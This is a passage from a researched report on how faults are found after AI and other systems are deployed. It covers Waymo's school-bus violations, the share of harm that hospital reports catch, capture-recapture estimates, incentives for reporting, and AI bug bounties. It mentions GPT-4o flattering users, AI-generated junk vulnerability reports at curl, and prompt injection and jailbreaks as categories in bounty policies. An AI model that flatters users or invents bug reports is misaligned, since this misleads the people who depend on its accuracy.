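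Users' reports are also a poor guide to the size of a decline. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Nolan that his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's figure of 3% is far smaller, but it came from one evaluation of one instruction, while Kennedy's team was judging the tool in use. The security company Veracode used a narrower measure and found hardly any change, with vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

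### Waymo taxis and Austin's school buses

The last case involves people who had not used the AI system. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, including Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and to stay stopped until the bus moves. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so while children were getting on or off.

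Austin's school district installed cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who break this law. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the cameras send footage to a contractor, whose staff pick out likely offences. District police then review them and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo is the registered owner of its driverless taxis, so it also learned of a possible fault from each citation.

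At first, nobody at the district had noticed a pattern. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant police chief said the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The district reviewed its footage only after someone filmed an incident in Atlanta on a phone. That incident also prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report and no consumer complaints. The regulator still thought earlier incidents were very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

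The following sequence draws on three sources. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's own chronology. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) sets out the complaint from the district's lawyers, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* covers their earlier letter.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
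|---|---|
| August | The school year starts, and bus cameras begin filming violations by Waymo cars |
| Mid-September | Waymo broadly deploys the software release that it later blames |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring identifies a car that slowed for a bus and then passed it; the Atlanta incident happens the same day |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 29 October | The district writes to Waymo about 12 violations |
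| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix across its fleet |
| 20 November | The district counts 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving at school-run hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's monitoring did identify an event on 22 September that the company later recognised as the first known example of the defect. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause. The car would stop for a bus, the software would wrongly classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo approved the fix one day after the district's letter, but its engineers had already been working on the problem.

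The bus cameras nevertheless recorded violations that Waymo's explanation does not cover. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before Waymo produced the software it blamed.

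Austin's cameras also let the district check whether Waymo's fix had worked. The district's lawyers complained that five violations had happened after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo offered reassurance about its software updates. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the 19 videos end on 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November. The five violations therefore suggest that the reassurance was premature, not that the completed fix had failed. Violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January are stronger evidence against the fix because they happened after it was fully installed.

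The January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, reports that the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus. An onlooker would have seen something like the autumn violations, and only Waymo's records could show the remote assistant's mistake.

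Human drivers break this law too. By January the district had issued more than 7,000 citations, 24 of them to Waymo, which maintains that its cars do better around school buses than people do. Testing that claim requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters. The assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Comparing a whole fleet with individual drivers puts Waymo at a disadvantage, but the same software drives every car, so one defect can recur across the fleet until the company corrects it.

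The district's complaint also gave the regulator specific incidents to ask about. Four days after the November letter, Topka emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025), citing the 19 incidents and asking whether it had a suitable fix and planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later. The company does not say that the email influenced the decision, and it declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, whether through a complaint or an internal process.

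In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The company has reported no collisions from the defect.

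## How much each channel finds when both are measured

To measure what share of faults people notice and what share automated checks detect, researchers have to search the same cases in several ways and compare the results. Few such comparisons exist yet for AI. Hospitals have them because staff keep adding to a patient's record after a mistake, and a trained reader can often find the harm in it even if nobody complained.

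### What hospital reports miss

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) draws on 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses had checked each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the flagged records and found 498 adverse events, which are injuries they judged to be caused by medical care rather than the illness.

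The researchers looked for the same events in four places: informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports. Only 18 of the 498 (3.6%) appeared in any of them, though the hospitals received more than 9,000 usable reports that year. Some complaints and claims probably arrived after the study period, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Doctors also often discuss complications in meetings that leave no formal record.

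The result was worse at three American hospitals with well-developed safety programmes. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on 795 patient records. In the first, nurses and pharmacists checked each record for "triggers", such as an order for an antidote, and a doctor confirmed any harm. This method found 354 adverse events. An automated scan of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained four. The trigger review found four deaths and 14 events that required life-saving treatment, while the voluntary reports included no events of either kind (American Medical News, 2011).

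The most successful method relied on people reading records, so these figures do not favour automation over people. At one of the hospitals, a separate team reviewed all available information on the same patients, which gave the researchers a better standard for comparison. The discharge-code scan had identified only 5.8% of the harmed patients. Another scan, which used many more codes, identified 46.6%, but it also flagged about one in ten of the unharmed patients. An automated check may therefore miss nearly all the harm or only about half of it, depending on what it is set to look for.

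A hospital study offers a better parallel to AI monitoring. For eight months, on nine wards, researchers compared software that scanned hospital data for signs of drug injuries with intensive record review and with a scheme that encouraged nurses and pharmacists to report. The software found 275 injuries, record review 398 and staff reports 23. Most of the software's alerts were false, even after changes to its rules raised the share of correct ones from 16% to 23%. The software took 11 hours of staff time a week, record review 55 and the reports five.

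Some of the largest gaps between active monitoring and voluntary reporting depend on a broad definition of harm. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, Meng, Wu and colleagues (2024) used triggers to review a random sample of 480 patients who had taken antifungal drugs at a Chinese hospital, and found adverse events in 28.75% of them. Over the same two years, staff voluntarily reported events in 0.77% of all the hospital's antifungal patients. The first rate is about 37 times the second. But the reviewers rated 193 of their 214 events as only "possibly" related to the drug. The 21 "probable" events can have affected at most 4.4% of the sample, which is less than six times the voluntary rate. Some of the voluntary reports may also have been doubtful, so six is not a corrected ratio, but the ratio of 37 clearly includes many events that staff had reason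 not to report.

Official American figures are somewhat higher. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), it asked hospitals whether they had captured, by any method, each harm event that its reviewers had already found among patients discharged in October 2018.

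Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 events, hospitals missed 49% and captured 94, or about 35%. The rest were unclear. Most of the captured events came from record review or real-time patient monitoring, so the newer figure doesn't mean that staff have become much more willing to report. Staff often had not regarded the missed events as harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Among 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17 and made improvements after 11.

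Voluntary reports in hospitals find about 4% of adverse events when measured against trigger-based record review, according to a 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023).

### Few reports, but about different things

A channel that finds only 4% of known harm is still worth keeping if it turns up problems that the others miss.

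In the Dutch sample, 348 patients had at least one complaint, claim or staff report. For 332 of them, no report matched an adverse event that the doctors had found. Of these, 286 had no adverse event in their records, and the other 46 had one, but the report was about something else. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues did not study the contents of the unmatched reports in detail, so it isn't clear how many described real harm. They note that reports often concern the quality of care, without any injury.

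The hospital with the drug-monitoring software provides clearer evidence. The software and the record reviewers found 597 of the 617 drug injuries identified there, and the other 20 came only from staff reports. Staff reported just 23 injuries in total, so the two more productive methods had missed nearly all of them. The reporting scheme took five hours a week, and without it the hospital would not have learned of those 20 injuries.

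A smaller study is often harder to interpret than its headline suggests. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008), in *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, tried five methods at two Dutch practices over five months. They identified 68 events:

| Method | Events |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire completed by 91 patients | 27 |
| Doctors' own reports | 20 |
| Review of 150 randomly chosen records | 11 |
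| Pharmacist's reports | 6 |
| Review of patients who had died | 4 |

No two methods found the same event, but the methods mostly covered different patients, so overlap was unlikely. More than 4,000 people visited the practices during the study. Even if all 20 events the doctors reported were visible in the records, a random sample of 150 records would contain fewer than one of them on average.

The patients' answers are more informative than the lack of overlap, because a reviewer is unlikely to find their two most common complaints in a doctor's notes. The most common was that the practice had breached the confidentiality of their medical records, followed by a lack of respect from the doctor or assistant.

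### Estimating what every channel missed

None of these comparisons can count events that every method missed. A technique called *capture–recapture* can estimate them. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share carries a mark. For two channels that look for the same problem, the formula is:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

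Suppose automated monitoring of the note-taking tool finds 200 faulty notes, doctors report 50, and 10 notes appear on both lists. Monitoring found 10 of the 50 notes that doctors reported, or 20%. If it also finds 20% of the faulty notes that doctors didn't report, its 200 are 20% of all the faulty notes, so there are 1,000. The two channels together found 240 (200 + 50 − 10), and both missed the other 760.

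Public health researchers use the method on real cases. *Hepatitis A surveillance* describes two reporting systems in Catalonia that recorded 547 and 216 cases, with 105 cases appearing in both. The formula gives a total of 1,125 cases, close to the published estimate of 1,121. Together, the two systems had recorded 59% of the published estimate. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* describes the same method applied to kidney injuries caused by drugs in France. A hospital cohort had identified an estimated 75% of cases, and the national database of voluntary reports an estimated 6.1%.

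The weak point is the assumption that the channels are independent, because some faults are easier for both to notice than others. The software and the doctor may well both notice if a note omits a medicine altogether, but both could overlook a missing afternoon dose. The next table uses invented figures, and the true number of faulty notes is again 1,000.

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | All faults |
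|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by monitoring | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reported by doctors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Estimate from the formula | 200 | 800 | 400 |

Monitoring and doctors each find as many faulty notes as before, but the overlap has grown from 10 to 25, almost entirely because of the obvious faults. The estimated total of faulty notes therefore falls to 400. A company that relied on this estimate would think 175 faulty notes remained undiscovered, when the true number is 775. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* warns of the same bias and adds a second formula that is less sensitive to it.

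Sorting the faults first solves the problem in this example because the formula is right within each group, but it may not help much in practice. The estimate of 800 subtle faults depends on a single note that appeared on both lists, and a second such note would have halved it.

The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be small if doctors mainly report what monitoring can't detect. With no overlap, as in the general-practice study, the formula divides by zero. At the hospital with the drug-monitoring software, the software and the record reviewers found 76 of the same injuries, which implies a total of about 1,440. That could be too low, because both methods depended on what the hospital had recorded, or too high, because each seems to have been better at finding different injuries. It still suggests that the true number was well above the 617 known injuries.

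*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* lists further conditions. Both sources must define a case the same way and cover the same period, place and population. Every case must be real, and the researchers must recognise every case that appears in both sources. Many AI companies would find this last condition difficult to meet, because staff may fail to match a doctor's report with the software's alert if the report doesn't identify the note. Missing five of the ten matches in the first example would double the estimate from 1,000 to 2,000.

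### What the first AI records show

Medical devices are the most promising place to look for a comparison of the two channels in AI, because companies already have to report some device failures. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for problems with 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They searched the FDA's database of reports, to which manufacturers must contribute and clinicians may, and a collection of safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

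| Where the device appeared | Devices | Later or already recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| Both | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Users may have reported some of these, since the researchers searched by name and may have missed some reports. Companies may also have found some faults in their own tests and recalled the devices before anyone reported them. Still, anyone who used these two sources to list the devices with serious problems would have missed about half of the recalled ones.

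The recalls also allow a test of capture–recapture, because the true total is known. The FDA reports covered 14 recalled devices, the European notices covered 15, and eight were in both. The formula therefore gives about 26 recalled devices, far below the actual 43. The most likely explanation, as in the invented example, is that a widely used device with a conspicuous fault is more likely to appear in both sources. This is only a rough test, because the numbers are small and not every device is on sale in both markets, but it is a good reason to treat such an estimate as a minimum.

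The individual reports also have problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 FDA reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Those products may have more users, or makers who report more diligently, so the counts don't show that they are the most dangerous. Of the 943 reports, 73% did not establish whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports concerned deaths, and neither reporter attributed the death to the device.

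Some faults cannot appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance may well be healthy. Finding the fault requires comparing all 100 predictions with the diagnoses, as monitoring would. They also describe doctors who stop looking at a tool because they find it useless. That would be worth knowing, but few people would think to report it.

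Outside medicine, there are counts of AI incidents but no matched comparison. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. These numbers are unsuitable for the formula because the two databases use different definitions, and the OECD's also picks up general stories about a trend. The databases are also not independent, because both depend heavily on published coverage.

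Even identifying the AI cases can be laborious. For *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers had to sift regulators' records partly by hand because the device naming system has no AI-specific codes.

Work on capture–recapture for AI systems themselves has only just begun. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to AI agents with incomplete logs and sets out six conditions for its use. It uses only synthetic data and compares one log with another, not with people's reports.

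### How far the hospital results carry over

The general pattern probably applies to AI. Voluntary reports are likely to cover a small share of the problems, and many will concern things that monitoring missed. Both results recur across hospitals with different staff, definitions and methods, and people fail to recognise harm and software misses problems outside medicine too.

The 4% figure may not carry over to AI. Hospital staff are often reporting their own mistakes or a colleague's, which takes more courage than reporting that software left out a tablet, so AI faults might be reported more often. On the other hand, patients may not know that an AI system drafted their notes, which might make reports less common. It's hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer surely differs between a chatbot and a tool that works out of sight.

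AI companies would also find it harder to repeat the hospital studies. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in a third of admissions, so a few hundred records included many of them. Harmful chatbot conversations may be so rare that a random sample of that size would contain none. The hospital reviewers could also see later test results and treatments, whereas an AI log usually ends with the output. Reviewers who read only the log would undercount the harm, so reports would appear to catch a larger share of it than they do.

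These obstacles are smaller for a tool with a narrow purpose and a fairly common fault. With patients' consent, a group of clinics could draw 1,000 consultations at random and have pharmacists compare each recording with the signed note. Calling each patient a week later would reveal some of the consequences. The clinics could then count how many errors the software had flagged, how many the doctors had reported, and how many both had caught. Hospital trigger reviews commonly allow 20 minutes a record, and at that rate the comparison would take one pharmacist about two months.

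## What makes people report: ease, a reply, recognition and money

If a pharmacist did compare 1,000 recordings with the signed notes, some of the errors would probably be ones that a doctor had noticed, corrected and never mentioned to anyone. Her silence would be understandable. A report costs her time today, while most of the benefit goes to patients she will never meet. As a rough rule, someone who has noticed a fault will report it when:

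(chance the report changes something × value of that change) + reward > effort + expected cost of retaliation

A simple calculation helps show what each incentive changes, though nobody does it before reporting a problem. Suppose the doctor needs five minutes to find the form and describe the missing dose, and would give an hour to see the fault fixed for good. If she thinks 1 report in 100 leads to a fix, reporting is worth 0.6 minutes to her (60 × 0.01). That is less than the five minutes it takes, so she doesn't report. She would report if a button cut the time to 30 seconds. She would also report if the company visibly acted on 1 report in 10, because reporting would then be worth six minutes to her.

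Public credit and payment add to the reward for reporting. A duty to report penalises silence if somebody enforces it. For an engineer who fears for her job, or a researcher who fears a lawsuit, that fear may outweigh all the other factors, and legal protection such as a safe harbour will matter more than a better reporting form.

The rule applies only once someone has recognised a fault. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people testing algorithms were unsure whether what they had seen counted as harm, especially when they didn't know what had happened to others. A reward would not have resolved this uncertainty.

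Most of the controlled evidence on these incentives comes from drug safety, where regulators have long asked doctors, nurses and pharmacists to report suspected adverse reactions.

### Less effort

A trial in Uganda comes closest to testing ease on its own. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025) randomised health facilities that treat people with HIV into two groups and analysed the 367 that received training. Pharmacists taught staff at all of these facilities to report on paper and through a web form, and both groups got posters and six months of reminders. Staff in one group also learned to use a phone app. Over a median follow-up of about three years, facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports of adverse drug reactions per 100,000 patient-months of treatment, compared with 5.9 at the other facilities. Using a statistical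 model, the researchers estimated the increase at 73% (95% confidence interval 26% to 137%).

That is a useful gain from a modest change, but reporting started from a very low level. Even with the app, staff sent about one report for every 790 years of treatment. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* summarises a wider review that concluded that electronic tools help people who already mean to report, while teaching and reminders prompt them to do it.

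In *Community pharmacists' knowledge and perspectives of reporting adverse drug reactions in Australia*, 92% of respondents said that a report already filled in with the patient's details would encourage them to report. Similarly, when a doctor corrects a draft, the note-taking tool could offer to send the original, her correction and the software version, so that she would only have to agree.

Few AI products seem to be designed this way. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Common problems included feedback options that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what users would get out of giving feedback. eBay staff helped the researchers evaluate the designs, and the researchers tested their own prototype on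 13 eBay users. Such a test can show whether people understand a form, but not whether more of them would send it.

Users are less critical. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, 77% reported no barriers to using the product or submitting feedback. These findings are compatible, because a person who has never noticed a feedback option is unlikely to describe it as a barrier. The survey also found that the feedback features appealed more to frequent users and people familiar with AI. A company that relies on these features will hear less from occasional users and nothing from people like the patient.

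A longer reporting form can sometimes work better than a shorter one. *WeAudit* (2025) tested a form that asked people why an AI output was harmful and to whom. Answering takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-down, but 31 of 45 users said the structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. AI practitioners who read the reports said they could act on them, so the extra questions also raise the chance that something changes. It probably makes sense to start with one click and ask for more only from those willing to continue.

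### Training and reminders

Training can produce much larger increases than the Ugandan app, at least for a while. Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*, pooled five randomised trials and found that education multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7. The trials disagreed so much that this average is a poor guide to what any one programme would achieve. Workshops had the most consistent effect, though it faded:

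| Months after a workshop | Odds of a report, compared with no workshop |
|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 times |
| 8 | 4.0 times |
| 12 | 3.5 times |
| 16 | 3.1 times |

Telephone calls had a clear effect on total reports at four months but none after that. Letters were even less effective. Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011), in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, randomised 151 Swedish primary care units and sent half of them a one-page letter three times in a year. There was no statistically significant increase in reporting.

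*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes an Israeli programme of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, during which the intervention hospital's reporting was 74 times that of the comparison group. But the trial compared only one hospital with two others, so anything else unusual about that hospital could have contributed to the difference. Its reports then gradually declined. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a similar programme at a children's hospital, where reports rose during the programme but staff were sending none twelve months later.

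People may forget their training. They may also try reporting, see nothing happen and decide that a report is less likely to matter than they had thought. The trials can't separate these explanations, but interviews with health workers support the second.

### A reply

In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, Ugandan health workers said lack of feedback was probably their main reason for not reporting. One had told the regulator about several patients who lost their libido on a new HIV drug, but saw no result. "After a while we quit reporting," the worker said. Others kept reporting but left out details because they thought nobody used them.

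Surveys elsewhere found similar reasons for not reporting. Nearly all the doctors in *Impact of multifaceted interventions on the knowledge, attitude, and practice*, a Vietnamese study, said they saw no benefit in reporting, and just as many said they lacked time. Among the Australian pharmacists, 22% agreed that their reports led to no results or action.

In a small Swedish trial, doctors who had reported a drug reaction received either the standard letter or the same letter with extra information about the drug. Of the 49 doctors who got the extra information, 39% reported more than once during the study, compared with 22% of the 66 who got the standard letter. The difference was barely statistically significant. Everyone in the trial had already sent a report and received a reply, so the result is about keeping reporters and doesn't show how to recruit them or how getting no reply affects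 them. Still, the extra information cost little to add and gave doctors something they could use with later patients.

A reply about an AI fault could be just as practical. If the company told the doctor that version 3.2 fixed the missing doses, she would know whether she still had to check every split prescription, which she couldn't learn from an automatic "thank you for your feedback".

AI users who report problems often get no useful answer. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes people who email a developer and hear nothing more, and others who shame the company on social media. Posting takes little effort, and a company is more likely to act if thousands of people share the post. Dai and colleagues point out that this works only for faults that make popular posts. GPT-4o's flattery was funny, easy to demonstrate and familiar to many users, but a post about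 a missing hydrocortisone tablet would be unlikely to spread.

Companies can at least tell people that reporting is possible. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reacted well to messages saying that they could flag results they believed were wrong or harmful, and that feedback helps to improve AI. But people who like such a message won't necessarily report anything, and the message will lose its effect if the company never shows what it did with the feedback.

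A company that must reply to complaints may still continue the practice that caused them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints to their bank or lender, which must respond. But Dai and colleagues know of no case in which insights from the complaint database led to enforcement or new legislation.

### Credit and small payments

There is little direct evidence on whether public credit makes people report. Security researchers clearly value it, since many report faults to schemes that offer only recognition. A confirmed vulnerability usually receives a CVE number, a public identifier that the finder can point to when looking for work. After the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, refused to issue a number for a minor bug, the person who reported it spent more than four months in 2026 unsuccessfully disputing the decision. That person's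 motives aren't public, and a CVE number would matter less to a doctor or a patient than to a security researcher.

The evidence on payment is also thin. In one Swedish county, doctors who reported a drug reaction during a six-month period received two lottery tickets. Reports rose by 59% from the same period a year earlier, while a comparison county saw no change. The numbers were small, with 57 reports in the first county and 49 in the second. With only one county in each group, something local could also explain the difference. In the county that gave out tickets, 40% of the reported reactions were serious, compared with 32% in the other, so reports did not become more trivial.

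Two surveys asked people about payment but didn't measure what they did, so the answers are weak evidence of whether money increases reporting. In the county with the lottery tickets, 80% of the doctors who answered a questionnaire thought that a small bonus would not be a useful way to increase reporting. About 65% of the Australian pharmacists said that payment would encourage them to report.

### A duty to report

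Canada has required hospitals to report serious adverse drug reactions since December 2019. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 500 patients treated at one Quebec hospital from 2018 to 2021. It found 302 serious adverse events and no sign that anyone had reported any of them to the health ministry, before or after the law took effect.

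The hospital's own registry did contain 76 reports from the two years after the law, out of about 32,000 admissions. At that rate, the 250 patients sampled from 2020 and 2021 would include fewer than one reported case on average, so the study could not have detected a small improvement. Reporting still stayed very low. The 250 patients had 162 serious events, which implies about 20,000 across the hospital if other patients were similar. Staff would then have reported fewer than 1 in 200. The true share of drug-caused events that they reported may be higher, because the researchers counted any serious event in a patient taking medicine unless there was proof that the drug had not caused it.

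A legal duty to report affects whether people report only if they know about it and expect a penalty for ignoring it. Lavallée and colleagues describe the law as relatively unknown and are not aware of any country that has enforced such a requirement. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes a different approach in British Columbia, where developers built reporting into the software that clinicians use for patient care, so that a record made for the patient's benefit could also go to the ministry automatically. The developers expected legal mandates and education campaigns to have limited success on their own.

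### What AI bounties pay for

Software companies also have a tradition of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of faults within a stated scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) examined the policies of 264 AI companies. About 40% ran a bounty, another 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, some offered only a contact address, and 36% had no public channel.

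Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI faults in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies explicitly accepted or excluded each kind:

| Type of fault | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (text that tricks a system into following an attacker's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
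| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly want reports of faults that let an attacker steal something or break in. They are much less willing to pay for reports of the bad answers that ordinary users see, although Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents concern unsafe content. The usual reasons for excluding a fault were that it had no demonstrable impact, the model was behaving as expected, or nobody could reproduce it consistently.

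*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scheme that goes further than most, covering risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It opened on 25 March 2026 and covers attacks that hijack an AI agent into doing harm or leaking a user's data, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. To qualify, a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private contests for particular dangers, such as biological risks. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the reporter can identify specific steps to fix them. The announcement gives no payment amounts.

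Piao and colleagues place Anthropic and Google among nine "active supporters" of AI reports. Anthropic says in its policy that it actively seeks reports about the safety of Claude. Google accepts reports of attacks that extract a model's design or weights, and directs reports of abuse to a separate programme. It excludes jailbreaks, reasoning that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That limit is sensible for a security team, but people can be seriously harmed in their own sessions, as Jim was in his long conversations with Grok.

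Few companies publish what they pay for reports of AI faults. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that did. Twenty used the same rates as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI fault than for the most serious traditional vulnerability.

Bounties can cover social harms too. In 2021 Twitter offered a top prize of $3,500 in a contest to find bias in the software it used to crop photographs. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Twitter had released the code, so the judges could check entries by running the software themselves. Outsiders usually can't run a hospital's note-taking tool or a bank's loan model this way.

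### Who bounties leave out

If the maker of the clinic's tool adopted OpenAI's rules, an academic who ran scripted consultations might show that the tool drops the second dose in 70% of them, and suggest checking each draft against the transcript. That could qualify as a direct path to user harm with a specific remedy. But the doctor has only one faulty draft and doesn't know how to fix the software, and the patient has only a record of his morning dose and a memory of feeling faint.

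A reproducibility rule can also exclude serious faults. An attack that works one time in ten would fail OpenAI's 50% test, but an attacker who tried it on 10,000 people would succeed about 1,000 times. Many customers affected by Anthropic's misrouted requests could not have reproduced their problem on demand.

The company has reason to be strict because it must decide whether to pay. It cannot reasonably pay everyone who has seen a chatbot make something up, and a $1,000 reward gives people a motive to exaggerate. Dai and colleagues add that bounty programs usually resolve one report at a time, while many AI faults emerge only from a pattern across people. For example, an applicant rejected by a biased loan model cannot demonstrate the bias with a single refusal letter. Bounties suit skilled outsiders looking for faults that one person can prove, but everyone else needs a way to report problems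 that doesn't depend on winning a reward.

### When writing a report costs 50 cents

Payment can also attract reports that waste the recipient's time. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000, and writing any report takes an hour of work worth $20. Submitting one is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2%. If an AI model can produce the report for 50 cents, the break-even chance falls to 0.05%.

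The company's costs don't fall in the same way. If staff need half an hour to check each report, they spend 25 hours per valid report when 1 in 50 is valid, and 1,000 hours when 1 in 2,000 is. These are worst cases, because most reporters will have better odds than break-even. But someone with no reputation to lose and a script that costs little to run can send similar reports to hundreds of companies in an afternoon, and needs only one company to pay.

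Rewards for reporting can make a good report less likely to change anything, even without an organised campaign of false reports. Staff take longer to reach honest reports, and after rejecting 40 invented bugs they may read the next report less carefully.

### What happened at curl

This problem became severe for the small team that maintains curl, which runs on billions of devices. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, recalls a flood of junk submissions that grew intense during 2025 and early 2026. In a talk covered by LWN, a free software news site, he gave the example of a May 2025 report of a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of a web protocol. When maintainers ask about such reports, they may get a polite apology and more invented detail, because the sender is pasting their questions into a chatbot.

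The curl project ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 and began taking reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, the platform that had hosted its bounty, but did not resume paying for reports.

The junk reports then largely disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* says they are no longer a problem, even though almost every report now shows signs of AI help. Maintainers were again confirming about 15% or 16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post.

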